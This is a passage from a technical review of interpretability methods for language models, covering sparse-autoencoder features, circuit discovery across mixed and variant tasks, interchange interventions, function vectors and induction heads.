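| Rule completion | Apply a rule about made-up words, such as "every storpist is a stopin" | 78 | 22 | 20 |
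| Translation | Translate a word into the language set by the prompt | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| City and country | Recall which country a city is in | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

The last three columns give the number of features selected. For the first four tasks, a feature had to be active at the final token in at least 90 percent of the examples, and consistently active across different prompt templates and word sets. Translation is a mixed case, because the prompt specifies the language but the translated word has to come from the model's training. For the city task, the researchers trained a mask to find features that could change the country the model assigns to a city without changing the city's other attributes, such as its language.

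Some features recurred across the first four tasks. With the TopK SAE, sequence copying and word content had a Jaccard overlap of 0.40 (four shared features out of ten). With the Matryoshka SAE, word content shared eight features with translation and eight with rule completion. With the ReLU SAE, the highest overlap was only 0.13 (12 features out of 91).

None of these features appeared in the city set, which may be partly due to the selection rules. A feature that is active on nearly every prompt is unlikely to distinguish Paris from Tokyo, so the mask would probably exclude it.

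The pointer-like features affect the model's answers. Removing all nine TopK features for word content reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6 percent on average. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though the difference was only 2.6 points for sequence copying with the ReLU SAE. These tests don't measure how specific the features are to a task.

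The next table adds up the FEGA results for the three SAEs. It counts a feature once for each task that selected it and leaves out 8,750 city features that had too little evidence to classify.

| Effect on the logits | First four tasks | City and country |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| One line in both directions, or several clusters | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| A few dimensions | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19.1%) |
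| Diffuse | 74 (31.0%) | 2,589 (24.4%) |
| No class | 159 (66.5%) | 5,960 (56.1%) |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Hardly any feature in either group pushed the logits in one consistent direction. The groups differ mainly in the share of features whose effects fit into a few dimensions. In the city task, this share also varied by SAE, from 14 percent for ReLU to 36 percent for TopK. Hoang and colleagues describe pointer-like effects as overwhelmingly diffuse, which is true of the 80 features that received a class but not of all 239.

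### What a diffuse effect can hide

Hoang and colleagues suggest that pointer-like features have diffuse effects because the correct answer changes from prompt to prompt. A feature that helps the model copy a word must raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, just as a copying head must write a different vector for each word.

FEGA could miss such an operation completely. Suppose, as an idealised example, that a feature helps the model copy a different word in each of 64 contexts, and removing it always lowers that word's logit by 2 and changes nothing else. The 64 effects are perpendicular, so their average similarity is 0, and the best eight dimensions capture only 8/64, or 12.5 percent, of the variation. FEGA would find no simple pattern, although "lowers the logit of the copied word by 2" describes all 64 effects exactly.

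To check whether a feature has the same effect in every context, a researcher can measure its effect relative to the word being copied. In each context, the researcher would remove the feature and record the change in that word's logit, minus the average change for other words in the prompt. If the feature supports copying, the result should be a similar negative number each time, whereas unrelated effects should produce numbers that vary in size and sign. Sequence copying suits this test because its words are random, so the researcher can change the copied word and leave the rest of the prompt alone, or keep the word and change everything around it. If the feature performs the same operation throughout, its effects should be similar whenever the copied word is the same.

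A constant result could also come from a feature that makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicts, since that feature would support the copied word in every prompt too. To rule this out, the researcher would remove the feature on prompts where the model answers from memory, such as questions about a country's capital. Removing a copying feature should have little effect there, but removing a confidence feature should again lower the logit of the right answer.

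Measuring the effect earlier in the model could also help. Hoang and colleagues propose repeating FEGA at successive layers to see where a localised effect spreads out. For a copying feature, one could check whether removing it always reduces a later head's attention to the word that should be copied. Such a reduction would be the same effect in every context, even though the copied word differs.

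The comparison between value-like and pointer-like features has a related problem. The 90 percent rule selects features that are active across many different answers, while a feature for France may be active mainly when the answer is "France". Some of the difference in the table could therefore come from the variety of answers in each feature's contexts. Comparing features with the same number of distinct answers would show how much of the difference remains.

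### Addition in tables, citations and calendars

Anthropic researchers used *attribution graphs*, which *Circuit Tracing* introduced in 2025, to find a case in which a model uses the same operation on many kinds of text. To build an attribution graph, researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features, to approximate the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. They then replace those blocks with the transcoder and trace how its active features influence each other and the model's output on a single prompt.

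In Claude Haiku 3.5, the graph for 36 + 59 has one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. A feature on the second path responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for sums ending in 5. Researchers found what it responds to by plotting its activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

The feature was also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The year of a *Polymer* volume is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36.

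The researchers tested the feature's role in the citation by suppressing it and by replacing it. Suppressing it had only a weak direct effect on the output, but changed the prediction through the later features for sums. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy because the model gave the specific wrong answer that follows from the feature's description.

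The same operation can also have different effects on the logits. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but they also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result on the way to 27. Features that respond to the type of expression help determine which effect is stronger. Measuring only the final logits would make the addition features seem inconsistent, even though they have the same effect on the features for the sum.

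For the astronomical table, the only evidence that the feature has the same effect is that it is active. Because the examples were found by searching for activations, they don't show how often the feature is active when there is nothing to add. The graphs come from a substitute for the original model, and they leave out the computation that determines where attention heads attend. The researchers could not explain how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

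In a second example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for hours, days and months. Asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, explains in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that the model represents each number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers. Each remainder is a position on a circle in activation space. A module in layer 18 adds the remainders for each divisor separately. For 8 + 6, it gets 0 on the circle for 2 and 4 on the circles for 5 and 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* traced these computations to 28 neurons.

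In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, individual neurons have similar activation patterns across the tasks, and changing the module's output changes the month that the model predicts. The module therefore seems to perform the same addition whether the answer is a number, a day or a month. But the researchers had to make the signals on the circles many times stronger than normal to change the month, and Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete. The paper also covers only one model, so other models may handle calendars differently.

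## Grouping inputs by mechanism when tasks are not labelled

The comparisons so far began with tasks that researchers defined, such as copying a name or adding two numbers. But a model may use two mechanisms for prompts that researchers put in one dataset, and a component could then have one role on some of those prompts and another on the rest.

### What task labels make possible

Small networks trained on known tasks show how useful labels are. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task Representations in Neural Networks Trained to Perform Many Cognitive Tasks*, trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one time step at a time and carries its state forward. It learned 20 tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments, and one of its inputs specified which task to perform. For each unit *i* and task *A*, the researchers calculated the *task variance*:

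$$\mathrm{TV}_i(A) = \Big\langle \big(r_i(j,t) - \langle r_i(j,t)\rangle_j\big)^2 \Big\rangle_{j,t}$$

Here $r_i(j,t)$ is the unit's activity at time *t* for stimulus *j*, and the angle brackets denote averages over the stimuli of task *A*, or over stimuli and times. Task variance is high when a unit's activity differs between stimuli and zero when it is the same for every stimulus, however active the unit is.

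Each unit then has a profile of 20 numbers, and units with similar profiles can be clustered. Yang and colleagues found distinct clusters, including one whose units varied mainly in tasks that required a response in the direction opposite to the stimulus. Silencing those units made the network fail these tasks but had almost no effect on tasks that required a response towards the stimulus.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) explained such clusters in *Flexible Multitask Computation in Recurrent Networks Utilizes Shared Dynamical Motifs*. Their networks reused a few patterns of activity across tasks. For example, tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states, with one state for each direction. When the units' activity could only be positive, separate clusters of units produced these patterns, and silencing a cluster harmed performance on the tasks that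 used its pattern.

Calculating task variance requires knowing which inputs belong to which task. Suppose one neuron in a language model has a variance of 4 in task *A* and 0 in task *B*, and another has the reverse. If the tasks are equally common and each neuron's average activity is the same in both tasks, both neurons have a variance of 2 on unlabelled text. To tell them apart by variance, a researcher would first have to sort the text by task, or by the mechanism the model uses on it.

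### One circuit for two tasks

Circuit-finding methods don't reveal when inputs haven't been sorted this way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* deliberately mixed two tasks, addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which the prompt says which object is in which box and then asks what one of the boxes contains. It used EAP-IG to score the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 600 prompts, kept the top 5 percent, and measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers, on 200 new prompts from each task.

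| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works on the other task, but the circuit found on the mixture is at least as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only the last row could easily conclude that the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

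This happens because these methods average each edge's score over all the prompts. Suppose edge P scores 10 on addition and 0 on binding, edge Q scores 0 and 10, and edge R scores 3 on both. In a balanced mixture the averages are 5, 5 and 3, so a circuit limited to two edges contains P and Q. On addition prompts P affects the output and Q does not, and on binding prompts the reverse is true. The circuit can be fully faithful even though no prompt uses both edges.

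The edges of the real mixed circuit fit this explanation. Of these, 28 percent belong to both single-task circuits, 15 percent only to the addition circuit, 55 percent only to the binding circuit, and 2 percent to neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains only 43 percent of the addition circuit's edges, but it recovers as much of the model's performance on addition as the addition circuit does. More than half of the addition circuit's edges were therefore unnecessary or replaceable by other edges.

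The two tasks don't need to be equally common. When the researchers mixed indirect object identification (IOI) prompts with repeated-sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on the mixture did nearly as well on IOI as a dedicated circuit once IOI made up 30 percent of the prompts. On an equal mixture of these tasks, actually patching every edge gave a similar result to EAP-IG, so EAP-IG's gradient approximation doesn't explain the result.

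Mixing two tasks doesn't always produce a circuit that works on both. With EAP, the simpler approximation, the circuit found on a mixture of addition and binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on binding. The researchers therefore claim only that a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms, and that its faithfulness doesn't show that it combines them.

### Variants of a single task

The same thing could happen within a task if the model handles some prompts differently. To check for this, the researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Each pair they compared differed in one respect, such as the number of names, the wording, or whether the prompt used names or labels like "Person X". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variant in the pair.

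A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the choice of test prompts could explain. The median threshold was 5.6 percentage points. The table adds up the results for GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, excluding tasks that a model could not do well enough.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
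|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. But 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The researchers regard the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction as the best evidence for separate mechanisms. These include the change from names to letters in IOI, which did not transfer in either direction in any of the three models. The rest were another IOI pair and three pairs of binding prompts that asked about boxes at different positions in a list of eight.

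Some of the seven failures are small. The next table shows three of the pairs.

| Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's own circuit on B | B's circuit on A | A's own circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third and eighth box, Qwen | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Fourth and eighth box, Qwen | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Names and letters, GPT-2 Small | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The circuit for the eighth box recovers 0.92 of the model's performance on questions about the fourth box, but the criterion counts this as a failure because the fourth box's own circuit recovers 0.98. On questions about the third box, the eighth-box circuit scores 0.96 and the third box's own circuit scores 1.08. The criterion counts this as a failure too, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1.

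The criterion can also be too lenient, because it counts any borrowed circuit that outscores the variant's own as a success. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, while the circuit for lists of two scored 1.11. The borrowed circuit counts as a success even though it produces nearly twice the model's effect and so describes the model poorly. Measuring each circuit's distance from 1 would avoid both problems.

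One-way transfer is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that the two partly overlap. One-way transfer could also mean that one circuit is better than the other. On IOI prompts that mix both orders of the names, the GPT-2 circuit found on those same prompts scored 0.73, while a circuit found on prompts with only one order scored 0.85.

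The margin for chance accounts for the choice of test prompts, but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits found using separate halves of one variant's prompts had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.58, so two circuits for the same variant can differ considerably.

### Grouping prompts by their edge scores

The researchers then tried to recover such differences without telling the method which prompts belonged together. Their procedure adds a grouping step before the search for circuits:

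1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, using EAP-IG. Each prompt then has a list of scores, with about ten thousand entries for GPT-2 Small and about a million for Llama.
2. Turn each list into ones and zeros. Ignoring signs, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the prompt's total score. Mark those edges 1 and the rest 0.
3. Use principal component analysis to reduce each list to 20 numbers.
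4. Group the prompts with k-means. It assigns each prompt to the nearest of *K* centres, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

For example, if four edges score 6, −3, 0.95 and 0.05 on a prompt, their absolute values sum to 10. The first two edges account for 90 percent of that total and the first three for 99.5 percent, so the list becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. This step discards the difference between an edge that supports the answer and one that opposes it, although the researchers report similar results without it.

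To choose *K* for mixtures of different tasks, the researchers compared how tightly the prompts clustered with how tightly random points would. This gave seven groups each for GPT-2 Small and Qwen and eleven for Llama, and every group contained prompts from a single task. Each group's circuit was faithful mainly on prompts from its own task. As a control, they split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes. These groups mixed the tasks, and their circuits worked about equally well on every task.

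Within a task, automatic selection of *K* produced too many groups, so the researchers set *K* to the number of variants. The groups then largely matched the variants in the seven pairs that had transferred in neither direction. All the IOI prompts and 87 to 99 percent of the binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with about 50 percent under random assignment. The circuits separated less clearly. Different circuits covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth pair showed this pattern more weakly. Random splits produced a boundary in two of the seven.

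For the other 129 pairs, the groups' circuits did not consistently differ from each other more than circuits from random splits did. The comparison with random splits is essential because any split of the prompts yields circuits that differ somewhat, and a researcher could mistake those differences for separate mechanisms.

Matching the variants is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the method can separate prompts that the model handles similarly. In Llama, it separated sums written in digits from sums phrased as questions without error. But the digit circuit scored 1.00 on the questions, where the question circuit scored 0.97, and the question circuit scored 0.90 on the digit sums, where the digit circuit scored 0.93. Each circuit could nearly replace the other, although their Jaccard overlap was only 0.35.

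The corrupted prompts that EAP-IG needs may also reveal the task, because the researchers used a different corruption rule for each task. They changed all the numbers in a sum, one name in most IOI prompts, and only the box letter in the question of an entity-binding prompt. An edge can score highly only if the corruption changes what the edge carries, so part of the difference between the groups could come from these rules. Applying the same rule to every prompt, such as replacing one random word, would test this.

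The method groups inputs without task labels, but it still requires knowledge of the tasks, because someone has to supply a right answer and a suitable corruption for every prompt. This is rarely possible for ordinary text.

### Single prompts and clusters of gradients

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for one prompt at a time, without using corrupted prompts, in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, their method applies singular value decomposition to the matrices that determine where heads attend, and needs only one run of the model. They used it on IOI in GPT-2 Small, Pythia 160M and Gemma-2 2B, and found that the circuits for individual prompts form families that follow the sentence templates.

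A family can be represented by the circuit of its most typical prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* instead averages the scores within each family. Averaging is less sensitive to any one prompt, but it can mix mechanisms again if the grouping is wrong.

Franco and colleagues also report that the same name-mover head can receive quite different signals in different templates and still copy the name. "Copies the correct name" would then describe the head in every family, but a full account of how it finds that name would differ between families. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether one family's circuit works on another family's prompts, so the families could reflect different ways of reaching the same result.

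Gradients make it possible to group ordinary text. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) took many next-token predictions that a small Pythia model already made with confidence. For each prediction *i*, they computed the gradient $g_i$ of the error with respect to the model's weights, and compared predictions by the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

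$$\mathrm{similarity}(i,k) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_k}{\lVert g_i \rVert\,\lVert g_k \rVert}$$

Dividing by the lengths means that only the direction of each gradient matters. Clustering predictions with similar gradients then produced one cluster of predictions of the next number in a sequence, and another of predictions of line breaks in text with lines of a fixed width. The prompts came from unrelated documents, and nobody had defined these tasks in advance or written corrupted versions of the prompts.

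However, a gradient shows which small changes to the weights would improve a prediction, not which components produced it. A component can be essential and still have a gradient near zero, as in the flat part of the curve where EAP gives misleading results. Two predictions may also have similar gradients because they end in the same token. The clusters are useful for finding candidate tasks, but someone still has to check by intervention that the prompts in a cluster depend on the same components.

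### Different circuits for the same computation

All this work looks for differences between circuits, but a model with redundant connections may have many circuits that are equally faithful. An algorithm that discards edges keeps only one of them, and small differences between prompts can change which one. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also shows that several circuits with little overlap can support one task.

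*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested the idea by keeping the task the same and changing the words. The model saw five random words, a target word and ten more random words. The first five then appeared again, and the model had to predict the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, ranging from rarer to more common words in Pythia's training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands.

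The researchers found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests each edge in turn and removes it if replacing its value with the corrupted one barely changes the output. They ran it on three samples of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, Pythia 1.4B, pairs of circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.366, so nearly two-thirds of a pair's combined edges typically appeared in only one of the two circuits. By itself, this could suggest that the model copies rare and common words differently.

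But two circuits from the *same* band overlapped by only 0.385. Across the five models, these two kinds of overlap differed by 0.013 to 0.032. The difference was statistically reliable, so word frequency affects which edges the algorithm keeps, but most of the variation comes from repeating the search.

The circuits also worked almost as well on other bands, where their average accuracy was only 2 or 3 percentage points lower than on the band they came from. In the four larger models, a shared core of edges, those found in at least three of the five conditions, was enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

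Some circuits still transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands had 92.1 percent accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits found on the common bands had only 71.7 percent accuracy on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, because circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in circuits for common words. If that is right, some of the 86 one-way transfers between task variants could have the same cause.

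To check that their test could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers also trained small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant that the answer had to come from earlier in the prompt, and the other that it had to come from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the first rule depended on attention heads and the second on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and those for different rules by 0.21. Each rule's circuit was almost perfect on its own prompts but averaged 58 percent accuracy on the other rule's prompts, where choosing at random between the two rules' answers would give 50 percent.

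Another of their tests is less convincing. They replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt in another band. In all but the smallest model, the output then matched the other prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time. But this result came from a late layer, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia 1.4B, where the model may already have computed the answer. Two different mechanisms that write their answers in the same form would produce the same result.

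How a researcher evaluates a circuit can also hide the differences. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. A set of edges that can barely do the task then looks almost complete, because the evaluation restores edges that the algorithm removed.

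These results undermine any argument based only on low overlap, but they don't show that tasks never contain several mechanisms. Changing a word's frequency doesn't change the copying task, but asking about the eighth box instead of the third might require a different way of finding the answer. The shortfall in the box task is also much larger, at 54 percentage points compared with 2 or 3 between frequency bands. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also cites separate work on entity binding that found three interacting mechanisms, so at least for that task the evidence doesn't come only from comparing circuits.

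### IOI prompts with two repeated names

A circuit that works on a new variant can also be misleading. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) took the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small and tested it on prompts that repeat the correct name. Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts only on the full model. One variant inserts the words "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. Both names then occur twice, so a circuit that rules out repeated names should fail. In another variant, Mary occurs three times. The table gives the correct name's average lead over the other name, in logits.

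| Mentions of the correct name | Full model | Circuit | Circuit's lead as a share of the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra mentions make the task harder for the model but barely affect the circuit's performance. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the evaluation method, which replaces everything outside the circuit with average values. Only "John" is repeated in the original prompts, so the circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such path from the other words. On the new prompts, the evaluation therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated. The circuit receives only the signal about "John", so it suppresses that name and predicts the right answer.

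One S-inhibition head's attention fits this account. In the full model, the head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but when the circuit runs alone, the head attends mainly to "John". The circuit therefore succeeds by a method that the full model doesn't use, and a researcher who measured only the circuit's accuracy would mistake this success for evidence that the mechanism generalises.

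Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the two variants and found all the components of the original circuit, with extra edges from the added words. The edge overlap with the original circuit was 92 percent for two mentions of the correct name and 85 percent for three. They conclude that the model reuses the circuit flexibly, though the same components could still respond to conflicting signals in a way the original description doesn't cover.

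*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* includes nearly the same change among its prompt variants, a sentence saying that Mary was talking on the phone. On GPT-2 Small, the circuits compared for this kind of variation had Jaccard overlaps of only 0.52 to 0.57. On the new prompts, the circuit for the original prompts had a faithfulness of 0.61, slightly better than the 0.56 of the new prompts' own circuit. On the original prompts, the new prompts' circuit scored 0.55, while the original circuit scored 0.73. Nearly the same change to the prompt can therefore look like near-complete reuse or like one-way transfer, depending on how researchers find and compare the circuits.

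To judge whether two groups of prompts use different mechanisms, a researcher needs to know how much circuits vary within one group. Suppose a circuit from group *A* has a faithfulness of 0.90 on new prompts from *A*, and a circuit from group *B* has 0.80 on the same prompts. This gap of 0.10 may exceed the variation between test samples. But if a second circuit, found on different prompts from *A*, scores only 0.82, variation within *A* accounts for most of the gap. If the second circuit scores 0.89, variation within *A* explains little of the gap, and the next step is to find which edges *B*'s circuit lacks and whether restoring them raises its faithfulness on *A*.

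## Testing whether a function carries over to another task

The same components can be active in two groups of prompts even if their activations mean different things in each. A stronger test than looking for shared components is to move an activation from one prompt into another. If the activation carries the operation "subtract", moving it into a prompt that asks for addition should make the model subtract. The repair of the Colored Objects circuit was a weaker test, because the researchers used the right answer to set the heads' attention by hand. In a transfer test, the model itself has to produce the activation while processing another prompt.

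### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* is activation patching in which the researcher first uses a simple causal model of the task to predict the patched model's output. For arithmetic, the causal model might have three variables (an operation and two numbers), and the researcher claims that a certain component holds one of them.

Suppose the source prompt asks for 9 − 4 and the target prompt asks for 6 + 2. The researcher copies the component's activation from the source into the target. The result depends on what the activation carries:

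| What the activation carries | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| The operation | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| The second number | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| The source's answer | 5 |

The numbers have to be chosen so that moving the operation and moving the answer give different results. If the source were 8 − 4, both would give 4.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of patched runs in which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) explains that at 100 percent, the causal model faithfully describes the network under the interventions tested. The choice of prompt pairs can inflate the score. If both prompts require the same operation in half of the pairs, a patch that does nothing will still score 50 percent, because the network's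 unpatched answer already matches the prediction in those pairs. The informative pairs are those in which the prediction differs from the unpatched answer.

### Four kinds of evidence about the same heads

In 2026, a researcher compared this test with three weaker ones on attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts covered five kinds of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, classifying numbers as odd or prime, ordering dates, and adding or subtracting hours. For each kind, the researcher selected heads whose removal lowered the log-probability of the right answer more on those prompts than on the others. The tests were:

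- **Necessity:** does removing the head harm the answers?
- **Decodability:** can a simple classifier read task information from the head's activation?
- **Same-prompt repair:** after removing the head, does restoring its original activation on the same prompt undo the damage?
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** does moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation redirect the answer?

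In a transfer pair, the source task might be to find the largest of four numbers, and the target task to find the smallest of the same four. If the model gives the largest number after the transfer, the head could have carried either the operation or just the answer. The activation could also carry much other information about the source prompt, so the researcher used several controls. In the *same-answer control*, the prompts have the same answer but require different computations. In the *same-computation control*, they require the same computation but differ in content or wording. A *random control* makes an arbitrary change of the same size. If a control changes the output as much as the main test does, the effect isn't specific to the operation.

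One head in Qwen shows why controls are needed to judge whether a transfer succeeded. On questions about times, restoring the head's activation in the second half of the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage from removing it. Moving in its activation from another prompt raised the log-probability of that prompt's answer by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. The rise was larger, 1.338, in the same-computation control. Impossible answers also became more likely, so the activation seems to carry general information about the source prompt.

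The table shows this head and four others.

| Model and prompts | Share of damage repaired | Change in log-probability of the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, number classes | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 0.95 | +0.126 |

The small rise for Mistral's comparisons also failed the control. The patch narrowed the log-probability gap between the source's answer and the correct one by 0.236, but patching from a source with the same comparison narrowed it by 0.279. None of the heads or groups of heads that passed the repair test produced a clean transfer.

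Repair is weaker evidence than it looks because it returns a head's entire activation to the prompt it came from. This restores everything that later components use from the head, whether that is the operation, a number or something constant across prompts. A repair of 1.00 therefore doesn't show what the activation carries.

In the decodability test on Mistral's date prompts, a classifier using five heads together identified the kind of prompt with 93 percent accuracy. But the activation of the head in the table distinguished "before" from "after" only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. If an activation barely distinguishes two operations, there is little reason to expect it to transfer one of them. Random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of prompt at least as well as the selected heads.

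### Function vectors

Other researchers had already moved a task successfully from one prompt to another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", for instance, the model should continue with "dirty". They looked for attention heads that carry the task itself:

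1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate a task.
3. On a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the correct answer's probability rises.
4. Average these effects over many tasks and select the heads with the largest.
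5. For each task, add up the selected heads' average outputs. The sum is the task's *function vector*.

In symbols, if $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is head *h*'s average output on task *t* and *S* is the set of selected heads, the function vector and its insertion into layer ℓ of a new prompt are

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in S} \bar a_h^{\,t}, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + v_t$$

Averaging over prompts removes much of what is specific to each prompt, such as the words in its examples. Todd and colleagues selected ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then inserted the vectors about a third of the way through each model. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, translation and capital cities.

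| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

One antonym vector produces different antonyms for different words, so it doesn't simply contain an answer. But it could work by making a whole class of words more likely, such as city names for the capital task. To test this, Todd and colleagues built a new vector that promoted the same top 100 words as the original. For antonyms, the new vector reached 4.8 percent accuracy, compared with 48.2 percent for the original. For capitals, the drop was smaller, from 83.2 to 58.1 percent, so promoting city names may explain part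 of that vector's effect. Function vectors also worked poorly when inserted in late layers, which suggests that later components have to carry out the task that the vector specifies.

Some vectors could be combined, but not reliably. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the vector for giving the first country's capital, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The result should make the model give the last country's capital. The model did so 60 percent of the time, better than the 32 percent that GPT-J achieved with ten examples. The same method worked only 6 percent of the time for translating the last word into French.

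### Heads chosen by attention and heads chosen by effect

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads do more than continue repeated sequences and play a major role in in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares these heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

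To find induction heads, they fed each model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice. On the second pass, they measured how much of a head's attention went to the token that had followed the current one the first time. To find function-vector heads, they scored each head by the effect in step 3 above. They kept the top 2 percent of heads by each score. In seven of the 12 models, the two groups had no heads in common. In the others, 5 to 15 percent of the induction heads were also function-vector heads.

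Induction scores and function-vector scores are still related, since function-vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the heads with high induction scores therefore also removes some function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt ablated the induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on tasks learned from examples about as much as ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the induction heads intact still caused a large drop in accuracy.

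Part of this contrast comes from how the heads were selected. Function-vector heads were selected for raising the probability of correct answers in prompts with examples, and the ablation measures accuracy on the same kind of prompt. Induction heads were selected only by where they attend. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selection and evaluation, which rules out overfitting to particular tasks but doesn't remove the function-vector heads' advantage.

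Which heads matter also depends on the outcome being measured. Earlier work measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The results don't contradict each other because the two measures capture different ways of using context.

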